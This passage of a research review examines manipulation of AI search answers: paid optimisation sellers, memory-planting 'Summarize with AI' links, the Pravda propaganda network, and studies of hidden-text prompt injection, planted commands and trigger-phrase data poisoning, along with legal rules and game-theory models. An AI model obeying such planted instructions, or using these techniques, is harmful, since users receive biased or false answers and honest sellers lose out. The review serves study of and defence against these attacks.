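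Publicity may have prompted these corrections, as with the Apollo-9. Germain had also invented traffic police officers who were good at Hula-Hooping. When the *Scientific American* interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's summary presented them as real.

Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain says this happened because the BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated the original claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If so, correcting a false claim can make it seem better supported.

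### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain's page copied a common marketing format in which a company publishes a list of the best firms in its field, puts itself first and adds perhaps ten competitors. Germain recalled a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list about 44% of the time when someone asked for the best of something. Germain did not name the study in the interview, so the figure is only a rough indication.

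A citation also doesn't prove that the list changed the recommendation. ChatGPT might have named the company anyway. In Chen and Koudas's data, it often named brands that no cited page mentioned. A proper test would remove the list from the search results and ask again, as Caville and colleagues did when they replayed their unedited pages.

Germain's other examples come closer to showing an effect on real buyers, though nobody has counted how many people acted on the AI answers. According to Gizmodo, one brand of cannabis gummies got an AI to say falsely that its products had no side effects. Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting the companies that ranked highly.

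### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants remember facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Some companies try to add themselves to that memory with a "Summarize with AI" button. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

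The assistant receives this text as a request from its user, so training a model to distrust instructions in web pages may not help. The recommendation stays in the assistant's memory until the user removes it, even if the web page is deleted.

Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses, not criminal groups, in fields including health, finance and law. One was a security vendor. Free software called CiteMET supplies the code for the buttons, and its promoters call it an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

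The report is good evidence that companies attempt this, but weaker evidence that the attempts work. Microsoft shows an assistant saving one such instruction from a fictional website, but doesn't say how many users' assistants did this or changed their recommendations. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot. The report's most alarming example, a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract on biased advice, is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security software that can search for these links.

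### What sellers promise and what they can show

*从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古, 2026) reports that sellers in China charge from 9.9 yuan to several thousand. The China Media Project (2026) lists prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) for three-month subscriptions on large shopping sites. Some sellers work for listed companies ahead of earnings announcements. For about 50,000 yuan a quarter, they guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the results will see the client's version. Caixin Global reports this guarantee but offers no measurements to support it.

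Sellers usually prove their work by asking a chatbot the same question before and after they publish the articles. If the brand is missing from the first answer but appears in the second, they consider the job done. Wang Dingtao, who works for an industry association, described this test to the Beijing newspaper.

The test is weak because AI answers vary. Suppose a brand has an 11% chance of appearing in each answer, the rate for small brands in Kumar's data, and a seller publishes nothing but asks the question 20 times. The chance that the brand appears at least once is

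1 − (1 − 0.11)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

The seller would therefore have about a 90% chance of getting a screenshot to show the client. This assumes the answers are independent, and some brands would appear much less often, but the calculation shows why a single screenshot is poor evidence. A fair test would repeat the same questions many times before and after the campaign and track similar brands that had bought nothing.

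According to 古, the answer changes with the model, the wording and the account, so a seller who promises a fixed position can offer only a probability that nobody has properly measured.

Estimates of the size of the business are also uncertain. In *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026), the research firm Analysys (易观分析) put China's GEO market at 250 million yuan in 2025 and forecast 3 billion for 2026. A commentary by 吕, *治理AI“藏广告”,需要“内外兼修*, puts the 2025 figure at more than 4.2 billion yuan, about 17 times as much. Both figures cover all GEO, most of which may be honest. Investors take the business seriously, and one company, Profound, raised $55 million in two rounds in 2025.

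### Search companies' rules

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. Since May 15, 2026, the definition has explicitly included attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the change only applies Google's existing rules to those two products. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may take action against sites that break the rules.

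One existing rule prohibits what Google calls scaled content abuse, producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help readers. The rule applies whether people or software wrote the pages, so it does not prohibit AI writing as such. The Apollo-9 articles would clearly break it. A single self-promoting list on a company's blog is harder to judge, because it is only one page and some readers may find it useful.

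Google can enforce these rules only in its own search results. Chen and Koudas found that most of the pages ChatGPT retrieves don't rank well on Google, so a Google penalty might not make ChatGPT less likely to retrieve a page. The memory buttons don't depend on search.

Enforcement is also difficult within Google Search, partly because of user-generated content, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026), which draws on research from Cornell Tech. If someone adds a false recommendation to a Reddit thread, Google has no spam site to penalize, and removing the thread from the results would also remove the honest posts in it.

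China's GEO industry now also has voluntary standards. They cover how to measure visibility in AI answers, contracts, pricing, and manipulation, according to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026). A seller that ignores them may lose customers, but it can be fined only if it breaks a law.

### Consumer law

In the United States, a 2024 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews and testimonials by people who do not exist or never used the product. This includes reviews written by AI. The rule also prohibits a business from passing off a review site it controls as independent. A self-promoting list on a company's own blog probably would not violate that part if the company's name is on the page, but an invented "institute" that recommends the company would.

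The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is submitting false consumer reviews to promote a product, or paying someone else to do so. Another is paying for promotional articles in the media without making the payment clear to readers. Many of the articles that GEO sellers place would fall under one of these two if they were aimed at European consumers.

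China has no law written specifically for GEO, but most authorities and commentators think existing laws apply, according to *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (Johnson, 2026). The Advertising Law prohibits false claims and requires advertisements to be recognizable as such. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers false publicity and attacks on competitors' reputations. A June 2026 guideline also restricts the use of "first" and "best" in advertisements that quote outside data. A company can't justify these words by choosing an area smaller than a province or a product category narrower than the official classifications (李, 倪 et al., 2026, *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷*).

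Honest GEO is legal under all of these rules. *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) proposes judging each campaign by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate.

### Fines so far

In May 2026, inspectors visited Baifu Technology, a GEO seller in Beijing. Six plaques on the office wall gave the company titles such as the most influential brand in Chinese GEO. Baifu had bought them for 2,400 yuan in total (杨, 2026, *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*). Its website displayed a made-up AI search result that gave the company a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. Baifu had adapted these figures from competitors' advertising and placed them on several platforms to improve its position in AI answers.

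The local regulator fined Baifu 50,000 yuan. Baifu accepted the decision and said the case concerned only its advertising, not the quality of its service. But it also could not prove the AI rankings of its 27 GEO clients.

In the second case, in October, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO company 50,000 yuan for working out what AI systems tend to include and then mass-producing false rankings, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). This is closer to the practice CCTV exposed, because the false rankings promoted the company's clients. The fine was less than the price of two of the most expensive three-month subscriptions.

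In the United States, the FTC has been pursuing companies that make false claims about AI products. In May 2026, it acted against three marketing companies over a supposed AI tool called "Active Listening". DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the thirteenth such case since 2024. The case did not involve AI search, but seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses, so a GEO seller that guarantees a top-three place without evidence could face similar action for deceiving the companies that buy its service.

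### Proof when only a machine read the page

Consumers usually see only the answer in AI search, whereas in an ordinary false advertising case they see the advertisement itself. To show that a fake page harmed someone, an investigator would have to prove that the AI retrieved the page, that the page changed the answer, and that the user relied on the answer. The AI may give a different answer the next time anyone asks, and the page may be gone.

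Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that if a company invents a ranking or a score to promote itself, Chinese regulators can punish the false claim without proving that an AI quoted it or that it deceived anyone. Evidence about the AI's answers then matters mainly for judging the harm and setting the penalty. The European ban on false reviews is similar because it applies in all circumstances.

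US law may leave more room for dispute. The FTC's rule defines a testimonial as a message that consumers are likely to believe reflects someone's real experience. A seller who hid a fake testimonial from human visitors could argue that no consumer could have believed it. The FTC could reply that consumers received the same message through the AI's answer, but it would then need evidence connecting that answer to the hidden testimonial.

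A regulator that accuses a seller of interfering with the AI service itself must also prove causation. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi say that one AI answer is not enough to prove it, and recommend repeated tests at different times, combined with records of unusual citations and logs of what the seller published and when. The hardest cases involve no false statements. If a seller publishes the same favourable facts on dozens of sites and leaves out everything else, the regulator must show that the overall impression was misleading.

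It is also unclear who should be liable for the harm. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi would hold the client mainly responsible if it ordered the false claims or knowingly allowed them, and the GEO seller responsible if it invented them or knowingly helped. In their view, an AI company is not automatically liable for quoting a false page, but cannot escape all responsibility by calling its technology neutral. According to Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, a German court went further and held Google liable for claims in an AI Overview. Manic expects such rulings to make AI search more cautious about naming businesses when information about them is ambiguous.

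Removing the original page may not keep a false claim out of AI answers, because other sites may have copied it and AI systems may keep citing the copies. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi therefore want sellers and their clients to keep records of what they wrote and where they placed it. Without those records, an investigator who finds a false claim on 20 websites may be unable to show that every copy came from one seller.

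## Do propaganda networks change what chatbots say?

Governments and their supporters can also write for AI readers, to spread political claims rather than sell products. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles a year and have almost no human readers. There is good evidence that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda they find through live search. There is much less evidence that the Pravda network is responsible, and almost none that it has changed a model through its training data.

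### Millions of articles, few readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the Pravda network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in its audit *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The sites publish no original material. According to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), software republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and relies heavily on machine translation. The same claim can therefore appear at dozens of addresses that look unrelated, which is a form of fabricated consensus.

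The commonly cited figure of 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024 is an estimate. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, found about 20,000 new articles every 48 hours on a sample of the sites and extrapolated to a full year. The true number may be higher because the sample left out some of the busiest sites. One of the English-language sites has 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million monthly visits to the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's Telegram channels average 43 followers.

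In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project concluded that the network "appears" to exist to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic the project called LLM grooming. Eight days later, NewsGuard wrote that it had confirmed this purpose. But NewsGuard had tested chatbots, whose answers can't show what a publisher intended.

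NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that pro-Russian propagandists had the idea, but Dougan is known for a network other than Pravda. The Pravda sites use search optimization and give crawlers a directory of their pages, as many ordinary websites do.

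The network also started in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so chatbots were probably not its original audience. Some researchers think it exists to show Western observers how influential Russia is, according to Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* Its operators might also be paid by volume, since copying articles by machine costs very little. Influencing AI is a plausible purpose for the network today, but the evidence is circumstantial.

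### CopyCop's machine-written newspapers

Dougan's network consists of fake local news sites. The security company Recorded Future named it CopyCop in 2024 and found that its operators used language models to rewrite articles from real news outlets, giving them a political slant. The rewritten articles make each site look like a working newspaper. The operators can then add an invented story, sometimes supported by a fake whistleblower's video on YouTube.

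Pravda translates and copies existing propaganda, while CopyCop generates new text that makes an invented story look credible. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported that leading chatbots repeated false stories from Dougan's sites in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard, which ran both audits, later found almost the same rate for Pravda's claims. The audits used different claims, so they can't show which method works better, but the similar rates give no sign that machine-written articles had an advantage.

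### Why one audit found 34% and another 5%

For its Pravda audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, on 15 false claims. It asked about each claim once with a neutral question, once with a question that assumed the claim was true, and once with a prompt designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no useful answer in 18%.

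Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 did so without such a link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. In other cases, the chatbot may have found the claim on another site or repeated a false assumption in the question.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers, or 1%, used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

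The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard's report doesn't give separate results for its three kinds of prompt, but if its neutral questions had produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two kinds would have had to average 48% to produce the overall 34%, which is plausible. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, also argues that the two studies don't contradict each other. But chatbots sometimes gave false answers to NewsGuard's neutral questions too. When it asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the false story as fact.

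The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

In the second study, the citation rate also varied widely between products, despite the low average. Copilot cited the Pravda network in close to a third of its 104 answers. Those made up almost all of the 34 answers, out of 416 in total, that cited the network.

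### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist. Three of their questions covered claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, and 9% of the answers to them cited Pravda. The rate was 12.5% for five questions about details that appeared only in Pravda's stories, such as specific claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Because there were only 13 questions, one unusual topic could change these rates considerably.

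One paper presents data voids as an alternative to grooming, because a deliberate campaign would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. This reasoning is less convincing about the network's effect than about its intent. A publisher that translates everything into dozens of languages will fill many voids without choosing them, and users will get the same false answers as if it had.

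Voids can also close as fact-checks appear. The Pravda article about the effigy was two weeks old when NewsGuard published its audit. When a commentator for the University of Technology Sydney tried the question again in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot called the story false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). But new claims have no fact-checks yet. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

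### The 2026 audits

Later audits tested other sources of propaganda and counted more kinds of answer. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, founded by the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics that mainstream outlets had barely covered. By contrast, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined what AI assistants told people about Latvia's parliamentary election.

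| Audit | Subject | Answers | False claims | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 Pravda claims | 450 from 10 chatbots | 34% repeated | 12% linked to false Pravda stories |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions on Kremlin-linked claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported | 8% cited Pravda |
| Demos study | Claims from Prigozhin's foundation | 3,000 from 5 models | About 17% supported, 31% used without naming the origin | Not reported |
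| GDI | Topics in data voids | 256 from 2 models | About 70% repeated | Not comparable |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election | 18,263 from 4 assistants | Answers generally factual | 4% to 35% cited hostile-state sources, depending on language |

Many of the answers in GDI's 70% included a warning. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 reported the Russian defence ministry's claim, then added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. GDI counts this answer as repeating the claim but flagging it. Under NewsGuard's rule, it could count as misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues would probably count it as not supporting the claim.

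About 20% of Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral Large's presented the claim as true. Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question also varied across eight attempts, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

Chatbots did better in a test of 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the claims and spread them less often than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR and NewsGuard designed the questions together, so the better result did not come from a group that had always played down the problem.

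Language can matter more than the choice of claim. In Latvia, 34.6% of assistants' answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. In a comparison with Sweden's election, the Russian-language rate was 20.9%. *Talking Points*, an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found little difference between languages, but it tested only western European ones. The number of answers citing Russian state-linked sources ranged from 9 of 60 in German and French to 12 of 60 in Spanish and Italian. English-only audits may therefore miss the people most exposed to Russian sources.

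Pravda supplied only 1% of the hostile-state citations in the Latvian study. Most came from openly Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants select sources, partly because the citations did not increase before the election. But a network that publishes at a steady rate might not cause an increase, so Pravda's 1% share is stronger evidence for their explanation.

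### Live search or training data?

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through live search or training data. A company can immediately block a site from its search results, but removing propaganda from a trained model is much harder.

Most audits can't determine whether a chatbot got a claim from search or from training. A link to a Pravda page shows that search returned it, but a missing link doesn't show that the claim came from training, because GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations. Dates can help. Russian state media reported the capture of Volnoye on July 19, 2026, and Mistral was answering questions about it in August, so the claim almost certainly came from search or from the question rather than from training.

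Live search also changed how chatbots handle false news claims in general. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they failed to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames live search for the increase in false answers. But the same figures imply that chatbots also debunked more claims, up from 51% to 65%, because they were attempting every question.

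DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for an effect of training by checking Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the openings of known propaganda articles to see whether it would complete them from memory. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

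This test could not measure Pravda's effect because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. An article's presence in the Common Crawl archive also doesn't guarantee that it will affect a model. The archive had nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the model could not complete any of the site's articles that DFRLab tried. A model that can recite an RT article when given its first sentence won't necessarily tell users that the article's claims are true.

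DFRLab nevertheless states that propaganda has already compromised training data and will almost certainly skew future answers. It cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of various sizes. But those documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing what a model says about Ukraine when thousands of other pages contradict the propaganda. At least one developer has filtered the Pravda network's domains out of a model's training data anyway, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes.

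The effect of live search is easier to test, because researchers can remove the suspect sites and ask again. GDI did this on a small scale with Claude by blocking 191 sites that it attributes to hostile states. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Blocking sites may also do little when the same claims are available elsewhere, as NewsGuard points out about Pravda.

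## What happens when every seller does it?

Most experiments so far changed one seller's text and left its rivals' pages alone. In a real market, rivals can copy whatever works. Tests with several manipulators suggest that a seller usually benefits from joining in, that much of the gain then disappears, and that sellers who stay honest fall behind. A larger worry is that AI systems and AI-written pages will influence each other until the answers become less varied or get worse. The evidence for that comes mainly from simulations.

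### Rival attacks on Bing and Perplexity

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studied "preference manipulation attacks", in which text on a web page or in a chatbot plugin's description makes a model choose the attacker's product or avoid a competitor's. In 2024 they tested such text on the commercial services Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published 50 pages on their laboratory's website about invented cameras, books and news, and put manipulative text in some of them. One camera page had tiny white text made to look like the end of a search result, a system message telling the model to mention only this camera, and the start of another result. Other pages contained a greeting to the chatbot by name and praise for the product, or a warning that rival cameras were a threat to the user.

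Bing recommended invented cameras 34.0% of the time without manipulative text and 59.4% with it, compared with 57.9% for real cameras from established brands. The paper presents the first two figures as "before" and "after", but they seem to come from the same searches, so part of the gap may come from plain pages losing recommendations rather than the manipulated page gaining them. This happened in a simpler test, where Bing always recommended both of two invented cameras until manipulative text was added to one camera's page. That camera was then 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as the other.

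These requests named the laboratory's website, so the pages were certain to compete. In another test, the researchers put a command on their GitHub page and asked about the laboratory. In all 23 trials where Perplexity read that page, across three models, it repeated the planted sentence that GitHub was the most reliable source. Attackers could also put the command on a third party's page. This worked on Bing at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successes the answer didn't mention the page that contained the command.

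Plugin selection could be manipulated too. A news plugin became up to 7.2 times as likely to be selected when its description accused the other providers of crimes such as human trafficking. Ordinary boasts, such as a claim to be the best news source on the internet, had little effect.

The researchers then had rivals attack at the same time. They asked for a recommendation among four invented books and raised the number of manipulated pages from none to four. Books whose pages were manipulated generally did better than the others, but every book did worse than when there were no attacks. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything once several pages contained commands. When choosing among plugins, it went back to a neutral news service or chose none.

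Nestaas and colleagues conclude that a seller should attack no matter how many rivals already do, but their charts leave some doubt about whether this holds for the last seller. The changes printed for Bing are 0.00, +0.32, +0.28 and −0.16, with no explanation of what they compare. If each number is the next attacker's gain, the fourth seller would have done better not to attack.

The engine results are out of date, because Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. In Chen and colleagues' more recent tests, fabricated evidence worked far better than hidden commands. Rivals today would probably use fabricated evidence, which the four-book test did not cover.

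### A game with two sellers

Nestaas and colleagues call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, gives it a mathematical form. Two sellers offer equally good products and share a market worth 1 per period. Manipulation costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A seller who alone succeeds takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers become so poor that the market shrinks to a fraction β, which they share. The expected profits are:

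- both honest: ½ each
- one manipulates: ½ + *p*/2 − *c* for the manipulator, ½ − *p*/2 for the honest seller
- both manipulate: ½ − (1 − β)*p*²/2 − *c* each

As an illustration, suppose two makers of air purifiers share a monthly profit of 100. Manipulation costs 2 and works 60% of the time, and the market halves if both succeed.

| | B stays honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 78 |
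| **A manipulates** | A 78, B 20 | A 39, B 39 |

If B is honest, A earns 78 by manipulating and 50 by being honest. If B manipulates, A earns 39 by manipulating and 20 by being honest. A does better by manipulating in both cases, and so does B, so both manipulate and earn 39 each, when they would have earned 50 each if both had been honest.

Suppose a regulator detects some manipulators and fines them, whether or not the manipulation worked. The expected fine is the chance of detection times the amount, and it has the same effect as an increase in *c*. An expected fine below 19 does not change what sellers do. Between 19 and 28, a seller gains by manipulating if the rival is honest but not if the rival also manipulates, so one seller may cheat while the other stays honest. Above 28, a seller does better by staying honest whatever the rival does. A fine of 100 with a 30% chance of detection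 would be enough, since manipulating against an honest rival would then bring in 48, compared with 50 for staying honest. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 280.

Fines so far look small by this measure. The chance of detection is unknown, but if regulators caught one GEO company in a hundred, a fine of 50,000 yuan, like the one in Shenzhen, would cost each company 500 yuan on average. The cheapest three-month subscription on the China Media Project's list costs 3,600 yuan.

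Sellers can also stay honest without fines if they compete every month and each threatens to manipulate forever once the other does. Hu shows that this works when sellers give next month's profit enough weight relative to this month's. The minimum weight is the gain from cheating once divided by the drop in profit after that month, here (78 − 50) ÷ (78 − 39), or about 0.72.

A partial defense can make manipulation more attractive, at least on paper. Suppose the sellers' weight is 0.70. If manipulation works 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.66 and they stay honest, because a war between them would cut their profits to about 28. If a defense lowers the success rate to 60%, a war would still leave them 39, so the threshold rises to 0.72 and they cheat. At a success rate of 10%, the threshold falls to 0.57 and they are honest again.

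Sellers can threaten retaliation only if each can see what the other has done. Hu calls this a best case, since real sellers see only rankings and answers, and a false review may look like a true one. Hu's model also assumes that the market shrinks, but Nestaas and colleagues measured a drop in recommendations, not in purchases. Hu's estimates of the cost range from almost nothing to 45% of the market's profit, so the model is better for showing the direction of each factor's effect than for predicting what sellers will do.

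### Copying the winner

Economists and computer scientists were studying this kind of contest before chatbots. In their theory of competitive search, publishers see how their pages rank, rewrite them to rank higher, and repeat. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) models this as a game in which each publisher chooses where to place its document in a mathematical space of meanings. The model also includes the different things users may want from a query, a ranking function, and a measure of what users gain. The study evaluates ranking functions by how stable the contest is and how varied the results are. It assumes that publishers know how the ranking works and that what benefits them also benefits users, but the second assumption fails when a seller invents a star rating.

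Students in early ranking competitions mainly imitated the pages that had ranked highest in previous rounds, according to *CSP* (2025), which presents software for running such contests with language models instead of students. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same copying in contests between people and models and in contests between models alone, and notes that it makes the documents more alike. The tour operator that came first with figures modelled on its rivals' did something similar. Training may also make models better competitors. In *RLRF* (2025), models trained on a ranker's feedback did better over repeated rounds than models that had only seen a few examples.

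In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to one page as its rivals adopt GEO. Each question had five pages, and the team rewrote zero to four of the rivals, using random combinations of styles, added quotations or AutoGEO's rules. An untouched page's visibility was 20.0 when no rival was rewritten and 18.0 on average across all levels of adoption. The fall was smaller, from 20.2 to 19.2, when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

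Rewriting a page still helped when rivals rewrote theirs, but it helped less. When all four rivals had rewritten their pages, a page that used any single style scored below 20.0, the score it would have had if nobody had rewritten. Puerto and colleagues had also found that gains shrink as adoption spreads. A model that read the rivals' pages before choosing a combination of styles did best, and its score was only 11% lower when all the rivals rewrote than when none did. But an AI judge's rating of how faithfully the answers reflected the original sources fell from 8.3 without rewriting to 4.9 with this method. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that the rating can't distinguish an invented fact from a true one missing from the original page.

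This loss differs from the one in the prisoner's dilemma. Visibility is a share of the answer, so the five pages can't all lose it, and together the sellers waste only the work of rewriting. In the four-book test, by contrast, the total number of recommendations could fall. It is unclear which case is closer to the live web. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that Nestaas and colleagues showed that attackers interfere with one another but did not show where a real market would settle.

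### An index filled with machine-written pages

Sellers who compete by publishing more also change what search systems choose from. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated this with 1,000 questions in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. For each question, they started with ten pages from Google and added 20 machine-written ones, one at a time. A small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote each new page by combining several of the original pages and adding distinctive keywords. Two systems then picked the ten best pages: BM25, a standard formula that matches keywords, and a ranker based on GPT-5 nano.

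| Machine-written share of all pages | Share of BM25's top ten | Share of the model's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

In the first row, there were only five machine-written pages per question, and on average more than four of them were in the top ten. Even so, the accuracy of the answers stayed at about 68% with BM25 and rose from 68% to 70% with the model.

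Yu and colleagues call this state deceptively healthy, because the answers remain accurate while the variety of sources disappears. But a good ranker had a reason to prefer the new pages, since they contained the right answer more often than the originals did (67% against 52%). They were accurate because they summarized human pages, which the simulation never removed or let go out of date. The experiment therefore measured the crowding out of human pages, while the later harm to accuracy is a projection.

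The team also tried pages in which a model had replaced correct names and numbers with plausible false ones. These took 24% of BM25's top ten when they made up half of all pages and 19% when they made up two thirds, but less than 0.1% of the ranking model's top ten. The answering model almost never cited them, and accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68% to 66%. This is reassuring about careless falsehoods but less so about a determined seller, because these pages were written without using real search results. Chen and colleagues' fake pages, which were written using such results, often misled models.

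### Answers built on earlier answers

A feedback loop forms when someone turns an AI answer into an article that an AI system later retrieves. *RAG Collapse* (2026), by Druck and Smith of Graphite, measures part of this loop by running a detector on pages that ChatGPT cited. The detector classified 38.9% of the pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. For questions that compare products, businesses or other named things, the June share was 45.8%.

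Allaham and Diakopoulos had found only 7.3% for ChatGPT, but they asked about public affairs, where official and news sources are plentiful, and used a different detector. Druck and Smith's count also included pages that mixed human and AI writing. Shopping answers may rely on machine-written pages far more than answers about public affairs, but the two studies can't show how much of the gap is due to the subject. Neither study shows how many of the pages began as an AI answer.

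Two examples show how a false claim could spread this way. A chatbot repeated claims from an article about the Apollo-9 wristband that was written by software. A search agent that cited the OECD's AI-generated entry on payment scams would repeat its undocumented claims of financial losses and attribute them to an international organization.

To see where the loop might lead, Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations with GPT, Gemini and Claude models. In one version, a model answers a question ten times from real web pages. It then expands one of its answers into an article, which replaces one of the pages, and the process repeats. They count the answers as collapsed when all ten name the same things or, for more general questions, when a judge model finds that they all say essentially the same thing. The answers had collapsed by the end of 79.6% of the simulations, but they did not collapse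 in a control without the model's own articles.

With GPT-5.2, replacing a single page with an article raised the share of comparison questions that had collapsed from 3% to 23%. Replacing every page raised it only a little further, to 29%. The models cited their own articles more often than expected from the articles' share of the pages, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality.

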